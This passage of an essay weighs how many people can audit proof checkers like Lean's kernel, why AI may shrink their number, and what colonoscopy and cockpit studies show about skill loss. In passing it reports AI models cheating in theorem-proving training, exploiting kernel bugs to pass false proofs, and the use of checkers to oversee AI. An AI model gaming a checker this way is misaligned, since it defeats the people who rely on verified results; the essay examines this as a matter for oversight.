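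The value of a clean report, by contrast, depends on how hard the auditor looked. Rival companies could audit each other, and Anthropic presumably has an incentive to find an error in an OpenAI proof. But neither company would gain much from finding a flaw in Lean itself, because both want the public to trust Lean checks.

DeMillo and Lipton write that OpenAI reportedly has hand-picked experts prescreen some of its manuscripts, and they say it violates peer-review ethics for these reviewers to know where the work came from. That goes too far, since referees in mathematics usually know who wrote a paper. A much better objection is that authors shouldn't choose their own referees, and it also applies to a company that chooses which AI will audit its proofs. The choice has to be made by someone who has no stake in the outcome and understands enough to choose well.

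### Deferring to a machine

Two days after the release of the Riemann proof, the astrophysicist and science communicator Angela Collier joked that her own "AI" had solved the problem, with a 250,000-page solution that she couldn't understand and nobody could check. The blogger sunshowers (2026), in *When science communicators spread misinformation*, objected that people can check the Riemann proof. Mathematicians have traditionally come to believe a theorem by understanding its proof, but systems like Lean are designed to let people accept a theorem without understanding the argument, provided they are confident that the system's logic is sound and that the program implements it correctly.

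Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral fellow in Montreal, is less satisfied. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he writes that he believes results checked in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who believes nothing until compelled to. Lean automates the skeptic's role, but Friedman considers its certificate a poor substitute for a human one, and wouldn't say he knows a result until he has studied it and convinced himself.

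Most mathematicians have no grounds for confidence in Lean's logic or code beyond having heard that people like Carneiro and Breitner examined them. Friedman's description is therefore accurate for most users, although Sunshowers is right that Collier's joke depends on a false premise.

But his standard for knowledge is too strict to use for deciding whom to believe. Mathematicians cite theorems whose proofs they haven't read, and few people, if any, have read the whole human proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Deferring to experts is reasonable if other experts could tell when they were wrong. A patient who can't judge a diagnosis still benefits from the existence of other doctors who can. If only AI systems could find fault with other AI systems' audits, no human could provide that check. The argument from authority therefore requires some people outside the AI companies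 to know how kernels work, but not every mathematician.

DeMillo and Lipton's older argument supports this better than their new one does. In 1979, with Alan Perlis, they argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which people read the proof, criticise it, generalise it and use it. They thought formal verifications were too long and boring for anyone to treat this way. The University of Edinburgh's *Feedback on De Millo et al Paper*, which comments on students' assessments of the argument, describes the argument's evidence as informal appeals to experience and one short example. The three also wrote that almost no theorems had ever been formally deduced or ever would be, which now looks like a bad prediction. The 2026 paper also predicts that formal provers "will always report *FAILED*" for truly interesting theorems, but Lean has accepted proofs of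 Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis.

DeMillo and Lipton were right that nobody would read the long proofs. But a proof checker's kernel is short, and many people find it interesting. They have rewritten it in other languages, tried to break it, argued about its design and proved theorems about its logic. Mathematicians who accept an unread proof are relying on that social process. Replacing the people in it with AI would remove the part of machine-checked mathematics that best fits DeMillo and Lipton's account of how people come to believe theorems.

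They also warn of a "Single Point of Collapse", in which one hidden flaw spreads through all the mathematics built on it. This exaggerates the danger, because developers can repair the kernel, run it over the whole library and see which proofs fail, though only after someone has found the bug.

Po-Shen Loh, a mathematician at Carnegie Mellon University, wants people to stay in charge for a broader reason. In *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (2026), he observes that no species has ever handed control of its future to a much less capable one. So if people want humanity to flourish, he argues, they must keep a human expert at every point where AI could do serious harm, from banking to drinking water. Because there are far more such points than experts, he concludes that AI companies will have to slow down to the pace of the people who can oversee AI, or disasters will force them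 to. Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) makes the milder claim that people will need more education as AI gets stronger if they are to keep control.

Loh's observation is too weak to support this argument. None of the species he compares built the other, as people build AI. And if the observation were a law, putting an expert in charge wouldn't help, because a far more capable system would override the expert anyway. The observation gives people a reason to want control, but it doesn't show that expertise will let them keep it.

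Proof checking is one of the more hopeful cases. A sound kernel of 5,000 lines can reject a bad proof even when the proof's author is far cleverer than anyone who has read the kernel. Only a few kernels matter, too, so Loh's shortage of experts should be easier to fix here than in banking.

### Safe AI and secure software

Some researchers want to use this advantage to control AI in general. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) presents proof checkers as a method of scalable oversight, a way for people to supervise AI systems that produce more work than anyone can read. A person checks the short, readable part of an argument and leaves the long, mechanical part to a formal system.

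For example, a company might ask an AI to write the program that decides which employees can open which files. A person reads the rule that nobody may open a file without permission. The AI supplies the program and a proof that it obeys the rule, and the program runs only if a checker accepts the proof. Amazon already uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for writing such access rules. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, De Moura talked with Lorica (2026) about extending such guarantees to a whole software stack.

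Gavran (2026), in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, explains why programmers have become interested in formal verification. AI agents write programs that their users don't understand, so the users need some other reason to trust the programs, and AI has made verification much less work. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, reports that Claude wrote a billion lines of Rocq for a single verification project.

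A soundness bug does more damage in software security than in mathematics. A false lemma may sit harmlessly in a library for years, but a false proof that a program is secure can let in an attacker the same day. The AI system that the checker is supposed to restrain may also have written the proof. Relying only on an auditor from the same model family would then be reckless, because both may share the same training flaw.

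Keles is optimistic about verification but warns that people mean very different things by "formally verified", and that systems described this way can still have bugs. A perfect checker won't help if the rule the person read left out something important. Software rules are often harder to judge than theorems because people haven't had a century to agree on what they should say. So even enough kernel experts would protect only one part of these schemes.

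### A bet on expert scrutiny

In 2026 Max and Thomas, who work on formal methods, bet $256 on how well experts will cope with deceptive proofs. Max wins if, within a year, somebody publishes a flawed AI-generated Lean proof that fools people for at least 48 hours. The proof must pass Comparator, the strict procedure for untrusted proofs, and at least two experienced Lean programmers must have spent time examining and discussing it. The flaw can be a subtly wrong statement or an exploit of a bug. The loser pays a charity of the winner's choice.

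Max has worked on formal methods and computer security. He expects AI companies to train their models heavily on theorem proving because a computer can mark the answers. Training of this kind regularly produces models that cheat. He notes that it is unclear whether OpenAI's models found all their Lean bugs in deliberate searches or came across some while cheating. He has also learned from security work that no system is guaranteed safe, and he predicts that a false proof will get past both AI and human reviewers.

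Thomas, who reviews code for Mathlib that manipulates other Lean code, agrees that models will cheat and that more soundness bugs will turn up. But he thinks the Lean community would catch a cheat quickly. Experts have many ways to inspect a suspicious Lean proof, and a trick that gets past one check tends to look odd in another. They can also examine an exported proof without running any of its author's code. Lean is a finite system, and its users collectively understand almost all of it. He worries most about a small exploit hidden in an enormous proof, and admits he may lose.

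The Collatz disproof took three days to lead to a bug report. Max doesn't regard it as a precedent, because anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could tell it was cheating. Claude's ability to spot the cheating is a point in favour of AI auditors.

Thomas's reasons seem good for a proof that experts already distrust, but the bet leaves out the more worrying case, a false proof that fools everybody. Max wins only if somebody finds the flaw, so Thomas would win if nobody found it within the year.

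### What people would still have to do

The surviving arguments for human auditors require some logicians who can read the formal theorem about a checker and judge whether it says that the checker is sound. They also require people who can search a kernel independently, without starting from a model's list of suspicious places. These people can be slower than AI and can miss most of the faults, as long as they don't miss the same ones as the models. None of these arguments requires people to read AI-written proofs.

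Judging a clean report is harder. An auditor with no stake in the result must be able to say which parts of the checker the AI examined, what kinds of fault its method could have found, and whether a repair removed the cause of a bug or only blocked one exploit. When the AI is wrong, the auditor must be able to explain why to other people, who would otherwise have no reason to believe a person over a machine with a much better record. Apart from reading the theorem, all of this probably takes long practice at finding and repairing faults, work that AI is now taking over.

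## How many people can audit a checker, and whether automation shrinks their number

No exam or licence certifies people to audit proof checkers, so an estimate of how many can do it has to start from what people have visibly done, such as changing a kernel, writing a checker or diagnosing a fault in one.

### A rough count

The list for Lean has nine people with a clear record of working on kernels or their faults, most of them already mentioned. De Moura, Adjedj and Breitner work on the official kernel. Ullrich is included on the assumption that his early years on Lean involved some work on it. Carneiro, Bailey and Selsam have each written a separate checker, Gopinathan diagnosed the Collatz bug, and Kumar helped build Candle.

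Other cases are less clear. Hulin and Jeremy Chen each reported a bug, but Hulin found his with GPT-5.6, and finding one bug that way doesn't show that a person could judge a report that found no bugs. Werner, Bresolin and Mamino have proved theorems about Lean's logic, but that work doesn't require knowing the kernel's code.

The people who wrote the checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena are the hardest to count. Removing the variants, the official kernel and the checkers that seem to come from Bailey, Breitner or Carneiro leaves about 20 of the 36. Some of the 20 adapt other people's work. For example, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"* describes a version of nanoda that represents variables differently. The Arena's table doesn't name authors or show how much of the code AI wrote. But Breitner's February forum post listed five checkers, so the list has grown by 31 in about nine months,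 and AI probably wrote a large part of many of the new ones.

Having produced a checker doesn't mean you can audit one, since someone who gets an AI to write it may learn a great deal about kernels or almost nothing. One checker in the Lean Kernel Arena is written in Vow, a programming language that Paulo Matos developed for AI agents to use. The Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes it as "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but it accepts two invalid proofs in the Arena's tests. The description may be older than the tests.

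Paulson and Adams clearly qualify as auditors of the older systems, but the totals below for Rocq, Isabelle and the HOL family are guesses of three to ten people each. The table counts each person once.

| Group | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked on Lean's official kernel | 4 | 8 | Four names; the high figure allows for less visible contributors |
| Wrote a separate Lean checker before the rush of 2026 | 3 | 4 | Carneiro, Bailey, Selsam; perhaps the author of a checker in Scala |
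| Wrote one of the other 20 or so Arena checkers | 0 | 10 | The high figure assumes that half the authors could audit a kernel |
| Found or diagnosed faults, and not counted above | 2 | 4 | Gopinathan and Kumar; perhaps Hulin and Chen |
| Proved theorems about Lean's logic, and not counted above | 0 | 3 | Werner, Bresolin and Mamino, if they could also audit code |
| Rocq, Isabelle and the HOL systems | 9 | 30 | A guess |
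| Total | 18 | 59 | |

Probably between 20 and 60 people can audit a checker. About half of that uncertainty comes from the guess about the older systems, which anyone could improve by going through the public change histories of those systems' kernels.

The range may be too low because it includes only people who have done something visible. In *An external Lean 4 checker (and a book)*, Bailey (2024) announced nanoda's support for the current version of Lean and a guide to writing checkers, and asked the "many domain experts" on the Lean forum for help. Some of them could presumably audit a kernel but have never had a reason to.

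For most purposes, though, the range is too high. Someone who knows Isabelle's kernel thoroughly would need months to learn Lean's, so a user worried about Lean can draw on perhaps 9 to 29 people. If the user also wants an auditor with no stake in the result, five of the nine clear cases are ruled out, because four develop the official kernel and Selsam works for OpenAI, whose own proofs rely on that kernel. That leaves Carneiro, Bailey, Gopinathan and Kumar, though Kumar helped write a rival system.

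### Who employs them

The Lean Focused Research Organization is this group's most important employer. De Moura and Ullrich founded it and Breitner works there, although de Moura also works at Amazon Web Services. According to slides from Lean, it employs 20 engineers, most of whom presumably work on other parts of the system. The nonprofit also supported Bailey's guide and his work on nanoda, so it has backed both the official kernel and the main independent check on it.

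There is no sign that this compromised nanoda as a check, and it rejected most of the summer's bogus proofs. But a shortage of money would affect both at once. The Simons Foundation describes the organisation as temporary. After five years, around 2028, the organisation will disband and become a foundation like the ones behind Linux and the Rust programming language. De Moura says that without the philanthropic money Lean "would be impossible to run".

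Carneiro provides some diversification, since he works in the computer science department at Chalmers, a Swedish university. His project to verify lean4lean uncovered one soundness bug before the AI searches of 2026.

With so few people, a lot can depend on one person's circumstances. Breitner began con-leche during a long leave before the birth of his first child. He had planned to spend the summer paragliding and cycling, but found that he was "really bad at not working". With no particular assignment, he felt free to try more experimental ideas, one of which eventually led to con-leche. Luckily for Lean's users, his leave came just after people started finding bugs in the kernel.

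### Thirty auditors over ten years

Suppose there are 30 auditors and 10% of them leave each year, because they retire, change jobs or stop keeping up with the code. Both numbers are assumptions, but they make it easy to see how the pool behaves. Three recruits a year keep it at 30. With no recruits, it shrinks by a tenth each year, and after ten years it is

30 × 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 10.

With one or two recruits a year, the pool shrinks until departures match arrivals.

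| Recruits each year | Auditors after 10 years | Auditors in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 1 | 17 | 10 |
| 2 | 23 | 20 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 |

Training time makes the problem harder to notice. Suppose it takes five years to become an auditor, and nobody starts training from today. The people already in training keep the pool at 30 for another five years. By year seven it has fallen to 24, and someone is worried enough to restart training. The first new auditors arrive in year twelve, when only 14 of the old ones are left.

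People may also leave in groups. If an organisation that employed ten of the 30 closed and all ten moved to unrelated work, the pool would lose as many people at once as it would in four years without recruits.

On the other hand, three people a year is very few. In June 2025 the Simons Foundation brought 57 postdocs, graduate students and other early-career researchers to New York for a two-week workshop on Lean. If three of them had become auditors, that would have met the need for a year. The number of mathematics students could fall by half without affecting the supply of auditors, as long as a few of those who remained wanted to work on checkers and could find someone to teach them and pay them. So general pessimism about the future of mathematics is weaker evidence of a shortage of auditors than it first appears.

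### The alarm among mathematicians

There has been plenty of gloom since September 8, 2026, when OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Two days later Ken Ono, a mathematician who had left academia for the AI company Axiom, spoke to about 150 students, postdocs and professors at Berkeley. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) recounts that he warned the students their profession "might not even exist" by the time they joined it. They were angry and kept interrupting his slides with questions. Axiom works on automating mathematics, so Ono has a vested interest in this forecast, though he has also staked his own career on it.

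The next day, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). Their main complaint is that AI companies treat famous problems as benchmarks. For mathematicians, solving such a problem was a sign that somebody had understood something new, and other people would then spend years simplifying and teaching the ideas. If AI produces solutions faster than anyone can absorb them, we may get answers without understanding them.

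In their declaration, the medallists write that supervisors often choose a student's problem more to develop the student's skills than because anybody needs the answer. They fear that if mathematicians don't take up and develop AI's ideas, "the crucial human transmission chain between mathematicians would be lost". The declaration doesn't mention proof checkers, but this concern applies to them too, and such a chain is especially fragile in a field with a few dozen people.

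Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) counted over 7,000 signatures within a week. It also published a reply by Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, who thinks the medallists' objections "will not age well". He points out that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding and even as a proof. He writes that it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI produces, but that this is also true of some human proofs. He may well be right, but someone would still have to train those mathematicians.

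The alarm extends to some people who had welcomed AI. Terence Tao, who signed the declaration, had been optimistic about AI in mathematics for years and had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI a few months earlier. Howlett reports Tao's change of mind in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion*. The article also covers the launch of an Association for Human Mathematics, which its founders began planning before the Navier–Stokes result.

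None of this shows that fewer people are entering the field. Ranade (2026) gives more direct testimony in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*. Ranade teaches in an electrical engineering and computer science department at Berkeley, and those fields are closer to an auditor's usual background than pure mathematics is. One student came to office hours the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement asking for "therapy". Another no longer felt like making any effort, since the models could do everything. The undergraduates who do research in Ranade's lab would once have applied for doctorates, but many now prefer to go straight into industry.

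Ranade's explanation is that families have encouraged children to study mathematics because it led to a steady job even for people who weren't brilliant at it. Nobody knows in advance who will be great, so society finds its best mathematicians by training tens of thousands of ordinary ones, just as professional basketball depends on school and neighbourhood teams. If the ordinary jobs disappear, fewer people will start, and some of those lost might have been great.

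The basketball argument applies less well to auditors, who need an unusual combination of skills but don't have to be the best in the world at anything. People who go into industry can also remain in the pool, because companies such as Amazon employ people to work on proof assistants. These conversations took place within two months of a shock, so students who were in despair in October may feel differently by spring.

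Figures on applications, enrolment, hiring and grants would be better evidence, but it is too early for enrolment figures to show whether the events of September have driven students away. Students who began an American doctorate in autumn 2026 usually applied the previous winter, long before the Navier–Stokes result. The first to apply knowing about the result will enrol in autumn 2027.

If Loh is right that human experts will be in short supply, auditors will become more valuable, but other employers of careful, technically trained people will also compete for them.

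### More people than ever around the checkers

Formalisation has been gaining people, even as mathematicians worry about losing students. A decade ago two people wrote all of Lean. Its library now has over 750 contributors, and more than 9,000 public repositories depend on Lean. According to the Lean slides, Lean has over 250,000 installations in code editors, and its users include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. De Moura told the Simons Foundation that "every week now some startup founder contacts us". Alex Kontorovich, who co-led the 2025 workshop, describes software engineers spending a few hours at weekends proving pieces of the prime number theorem for fun.

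Most of the library's contributors will never look at the kernel, but three recruits a year would be only one in 250 of them. Interest in checkers has grown as well. The Arena now has tutorial tests that guide someone writing a new checker through Lean's logic one feature at a time. Before 2026, beginners had Bailey's guide and other people's code, which were less convenient.

Work on proof assistants also seems to be gaining prestige. Ranade discusses the blogger Noah Smith's prediction that mathematicians will keep their jobs as people who understand mathematics, but will no longer be heroes. People who work on proof assistants, however, have rarely had so much attention. Lean won a software award in 2025 from the main professional society for programming-language researchers, and de Moura found people discussing the Collatz bug on X, LinkedIn and Mastodon.

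Many auditors also come from computer science, so a fall in mathematics doctorates would have little effect on them. De Moura came to Lean from automated solvers, Kumar worked on compilers, and Gopinathan found a fault in Lean's runtime by fuzzing, a standard technique in software security. But AI has taken over much of programming too, so students may doubt the value of a computer science degree for the same reasons.

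AI companies may draw experts away from universities and nonprofits. Selsam's work at OpenAI shows that an employee of such a company can still find and report faults, which helps everybody. Experts who move keep their skills and may use them more than before, but the public loses their independence and perhaps their time for teaching.

The fourth premise of the argument for keeping auditors looks doubtful if we consider only the number of possible recruits, which automation has increased so far. But interested beginners still need training to become auditors, and economists have reasons to think that AI makes it less worthwhile for anyone to train them.

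### Who pays to train a beginner?

The economist Gary Becker noticed that firms have little reason to teach workers skills they could use elsewhere, because a rival can hire them once they are trained. Silicon Continent's *The AI Becker problem* explains that employers get around this by giving juniors work that earns money while they learn. A law firm may bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate to review contracts. If AI reviews the contracts, the firm loses the income that paid for the associate's training.

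*Training in the Age of AI*, by Garicano and Rayo, models this as a bargain between an apprentice and a master. The apprentice has no money and can't credibly promise to pay later, so the only way to pay for training is to work. The master therefore wants the training to last, to get more work out of the apprentice. Whether the bargain survives AI depends on the expertise leverage ratio, which is the output of a fully trained person divided by the output of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. The abstract gives a critical value of e, about 2.72. Above that value, training is at least as profitable as before AI. Below it, training gets shorter and less profitable, and further progress in AI may make the career collapse.

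A stripped-down version of the bargain shows where e comes from. Suppose an expert produces X a year, and an apprentice who can already produce x a year is free to leave and earn x a year for ever. The apprentice works unpaid until training ends in year T, and then earns X a year. The master has to release knowledge slowly enough that staying is always at least as good as leaving. If people discount the future at a rate r, the most that the apprentice can be able to produce at time t is

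x(t) = X · e^(−r(T − t)).

The master keeps this output. Its total value over the training, discounted to the start, is X · T · e^(−rT), which is greatest when T = 1/r. If training lasts that long, the apprentice starts with an output of X/e, or about 37% of an expert's.

With a discount rate of 20% a year, training lasts five years. An AI that produces less than 37% of what an expert does changes nothing, because the apprentice is better than the AI from the first day. If the AI reaches 60%, the master has to teach everything up to that level for nothing before the apprentice is worth having. The period in which the apprentice works in return for training shrinks to about two and a half years, and the master's gain falls by about a sixth. If the AI reaches 90%, that period lasts only six months and the gain falls by three-quarters. Since taking on a beginner also takes time and trouble,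 at some point the master won't do it.

A second effect is that AI may make experts more productive. If an expert with AI could produce three times as much, the ratio in the last case would rise from 1.1 to 3.3, and training would be worthwhile again. Rayo told Kellogg Insight (2026) that "it's a race between the two".

Nobody has measured the ratio for auditors of proof checkers. AI systems are now good at finding simple bugs, so a beginner needs to do more than that to be useful. A trained auditor's verdict on a kernel that certifies much of new mathematics ought to be worth a lot more than a beginner's bug hunting, but hardly anyone pays for such verdicts. Another assumption of the model is that masters live off their apprentices' work. In this field, grants and salaries usually pay for training, so training wouldn't collapse just because a student's work stopped being profitable. But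 supervisors have limited time, and an AI that does a student's work faster gives them less reason to spend it on a student.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, instead models which expert a novice works for. The model covers tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by working beside someone who has it. Each novice works for one expert and ends up as skilled as that expert. The best experts have more applicants than places because novices can't pay to work for them.

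Suppose an excellent expert runs two projects with two novices on each, while a mediocre expert has no novices. AI then takes over half of the novices' tasks. The excellent expert now needs only two novices, and the other two go to the mediocre expert, who can then start a project. Output rises and nobody is unemployed. But the next generation has two excellent experts instead of four, and two mediocre ones who will pass on what they know. In Ide's model, this can slow growth enough to leave people worse off overall.

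The effect reverses if AI also saves enough of the expert's time. If the excellent expert can now run five projects with one novice on each, five novices instead of four learn from that expert. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the first case better. Several studies have found weaker employment among junior workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, though the studies don't track whom those workers later learn from.

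### The work that used to teach

Lean's history looks a lot like Ide's model. Ullrich spent years writing Lean alongside its creator, and it would be hard to design a better apprenticeship. For con-leche, by contrast, Breitner supervised Claude. Ten years ago, con-leche would have been a natural project for a doctoral student, who would have learned a great deal from it about how kernels fail.

The Lean slides describe another project of this kind. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, used Claude to prove that a safety check in the Move programming language works correctly. Claude repaired broken proofs, applied known patterns and handled routine cases, but Sergey had to find new proof strategies himself. The proof is 39,000 lines long and took him 27 working days, and he estimated that it would have taken five or six months without AI. A supervisor would normally give a student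 the routine cases first, and students probably learn to find new strategies by doing enough of them.

AI saves experts time in these cases, as Ide's more hopeful story requires. But so far the two experts have used that time to finish sooner and take on more work, and neither project seems to have included a beginner. That could change, since the Lean organisation takes interns. One of them moved a program verifier to a new framework, and the verifier then beat an established competitor on 24 of 27 benchmarks.

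The knowledge needed to audit a kernel is also less tacit than Ide assumes. Anyone can read the kernels' code, the postmortems and years of arguments on the Lean forum, and ask an AI questions about all of it. A motivated student far from any expert can learn much more this way than was possible when Ullrich started. It is harder to learn from reading which odd behaviour is worth investigating, or when a repair has only hidden the problem.

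Many of the people who wrote the Arena's new checkers probably had AI write most of the code but still decided what to do when a test failed. If half of them can now find a fault in an unfamiliar kernel, AI will have trained more auditors in a year than universities did in a decade. If almost none of them can, the number of checkers will have grown sevenfold while the number of auditors stayed about the same.

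## Evidence of skill loss under automation in other professions

The best-known account of how automation erodes skill is *Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983). She wrote about industrial plants where a computer runs the process while a person watches, ready to take over if something goes wrong.

Bainbridge argued that plant designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the operator with the rest, including emergencies. These are the hardest part of the job, because something has already gone wrong with the process and the usual actions may not work. An operator who takes over in an emergency needs to be more skilled than average, but one who has spent months watching is out of practice. Operators who no longer control the process every day lose the ability to move it smoothly to a new setting in a few steps. They overcorrect, and the process swings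 back and forth around the target. Their knowledge fades as well, because people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge also thought that people come to understand a plant only by acting on it and seeing the results, and that they forget most of what they learn about it in a classroom.

Automation can lead operators who once ran a plant by hand to forget how (skill decay), and it can keep new operators, who have only ever watched, from learning at all (failure to acquire). Bainbridge anticipated both problems, observing that the automated plants of her day employed former manual operators and were "riding on their skills", which she didn't expect later generations to have.

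Skill decay and failure to acquire a skill need different tests. To show decay, researchers have to measure the same people before and after they start relying on a machine. Showing failure to acquire a skill requires comparing beginners who learn with the machine to similar beginners who learn without it. Bainbridge offered arguments and examples but ran neither test, so others have had to measure the losses.

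### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Doctors who perform colonoscopies are good subjects for studying skill decay because their results are easy to count. The doctor slowly withdraws a camera through the bowel while looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. AI systems now analyze the camera's video and mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen.

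Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They first compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The drop has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

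This is the most widely cited evidence that AI makes experts worse, but it has serious weaknesses. In January 2022, in the middle of the study, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme. The clinics used the freed capacity to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. The later patients may therefore have differed from the earlier ones. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know the reason for the examination for more than a third of the patients. They also had no record of how long the doctors spent looking.

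The results on the AI days raise the same doubt. Doctors using AI in the second period found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. If the later patients simply had fewer adenomas, the detection rate would fall both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the doctors had become worse at finding adenomas and the AI only partly made up for it. Their data fit either explanation, and the difference between 28.4% and 25.3% could also be chance.

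Three months is also very little time to lose a skill built up over 27 years. The researchers argue that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much over a short period for reasons unrelated to AI, but the same reasoning makes it unlikely that the doctors forgot how to recognise an adenoma. A change in attention is more plausible. In an earlier experiment that the researchers cite, doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping them. Doctors used to waiting for a box to appear on the screen may look less carefully when they work without AI.

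van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, call this "skill reallocation". On their view, doctors who trust the AI to spot growths may spend their attention on other things, such as exposing more of the bowel wall, and this becomes dangerous only if nobody keeps up the ability to work without the AI. They offer no evidence that the Polish doctors put their attention to better use. But the doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and slightly more cancers (eight against six), so the growths they missed were probably the less dangerous ones. In their reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Yuichi Mori describe their study as "hypothesis-generating" and ask for proper trials.

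The main follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, June 2026), tracked 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI, and after its removal. It counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a slightly different measure from the Polish one.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
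|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, while still using AI on other days |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After the AI was removed, the experienced Norwegian doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been at the start, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish figure was 0.70, which is outside that interval. The Norwegian trial is therefore evidence against a lasting effect as large as the Polish one, though it can't rule out a smaller one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be real but temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. A temporary effect would fit a change in attention better than a loss of skill.

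The trial provides less evidence about failure to acquire skill, although it included doctors who had done as few as 100 colonoscopies. The inexperienced group did better with AI. When they no longer had it, they did about as well as at the start, once the researchers adjusted for differences between individual doctors. But the first and last phases were 17 months apart on average, and beginners normally improve with practice. The trial couldn't show whether these doctors would have improved more without AI, because it had no group of beginners who never used it. They may also have had little left to learn, since trainees in one earlier study stopped improving after about 300 colonoscopies. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

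A longer study also found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, put AI in half the examination rooms of a Japanese centre for three years and analysed 4,712 matched colonoscopies. Fifty-three doctors took part (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). In the rooms without AI, doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others stayed about the same. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring but notes that the study took place at a single centre, excluded beginners and had developers of the AI system on its team.

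Detection rates may also be too crude a measure. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese data, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in the rooms without AI. It attributes this to the AI distracting doctors with trivial growths. If so, the AI did harm while it was switched on, which is a different problem from skill decay, and a study that counted only adenomas would miss it.

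The 2026 review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the studies of deskilling inconsistent. In another review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) treats the Polish result as a signal from a single study that may be confounded. On this evidence, lasting skill loss among experienced doctors is possible but unproven.

### Pilots who lost track of the flight

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer. An autopilot moves the controls, a "flight director" shows which movements are needed, and a flight management computer follows a route that the pilots enter before departure. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a NASA simulator and removed these aids in different combinations. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours.

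The 16 pilots could still fly by hand. When they approached the airport area without the autopilot or flight director, they missed 15% of their assigned speeds, compared with 8% on autopilot, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Only two said they ever practised flying this way.

The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate with radio beacons instead of the computer. Only one made no significant error. Seven were off by two nautical miles or more in locating the point where a pilot who can't see the runway must abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. The pilots still knew how to use the equipment, since all but one tuned the beacon correctly and all but one flew to it. Their mistakes came from losing track of where they were and what had to happen next, which the computer normally tracks for them.

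The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures. When one altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 looked at the other altimeters, which were working. When one heading indicator went wrong, only nine pilots worked out the problem. Blocking the airspeed sensors caused more difficulty because it made every airspeed reading wrong. Fifteen pilots diagnosed the fault, but 15 also slowed down enough to set off the warning that the aircraft was about to stall, and eight set it off at least four times. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that the training covers only a few familiar failures.

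The researchers tested each pilot once and had no earlier scores, so they couldn't measure how much the pilots' skills had declined. All 16 pilots reported considerable early training in radio navigation, and none had practised it recently, which points to decay. But three had little training with puzzling instruments, so some of the trouble with failures may reflect skills they never learned. Casner and colleagues also describe a 1971 study that did have a baseline, in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots until they were proficient, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots still handled the controls well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to picture the aircraft's position had declined a lot.

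Casner and colleagues also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). The researchers think that pilots who keep following the flight while the computer navigates also keep their skills. They may be right, but the correlation comes from only 16 pilots, and those who daydreamed more may have been worse navigators to begin with.

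### An accounting firm without its software

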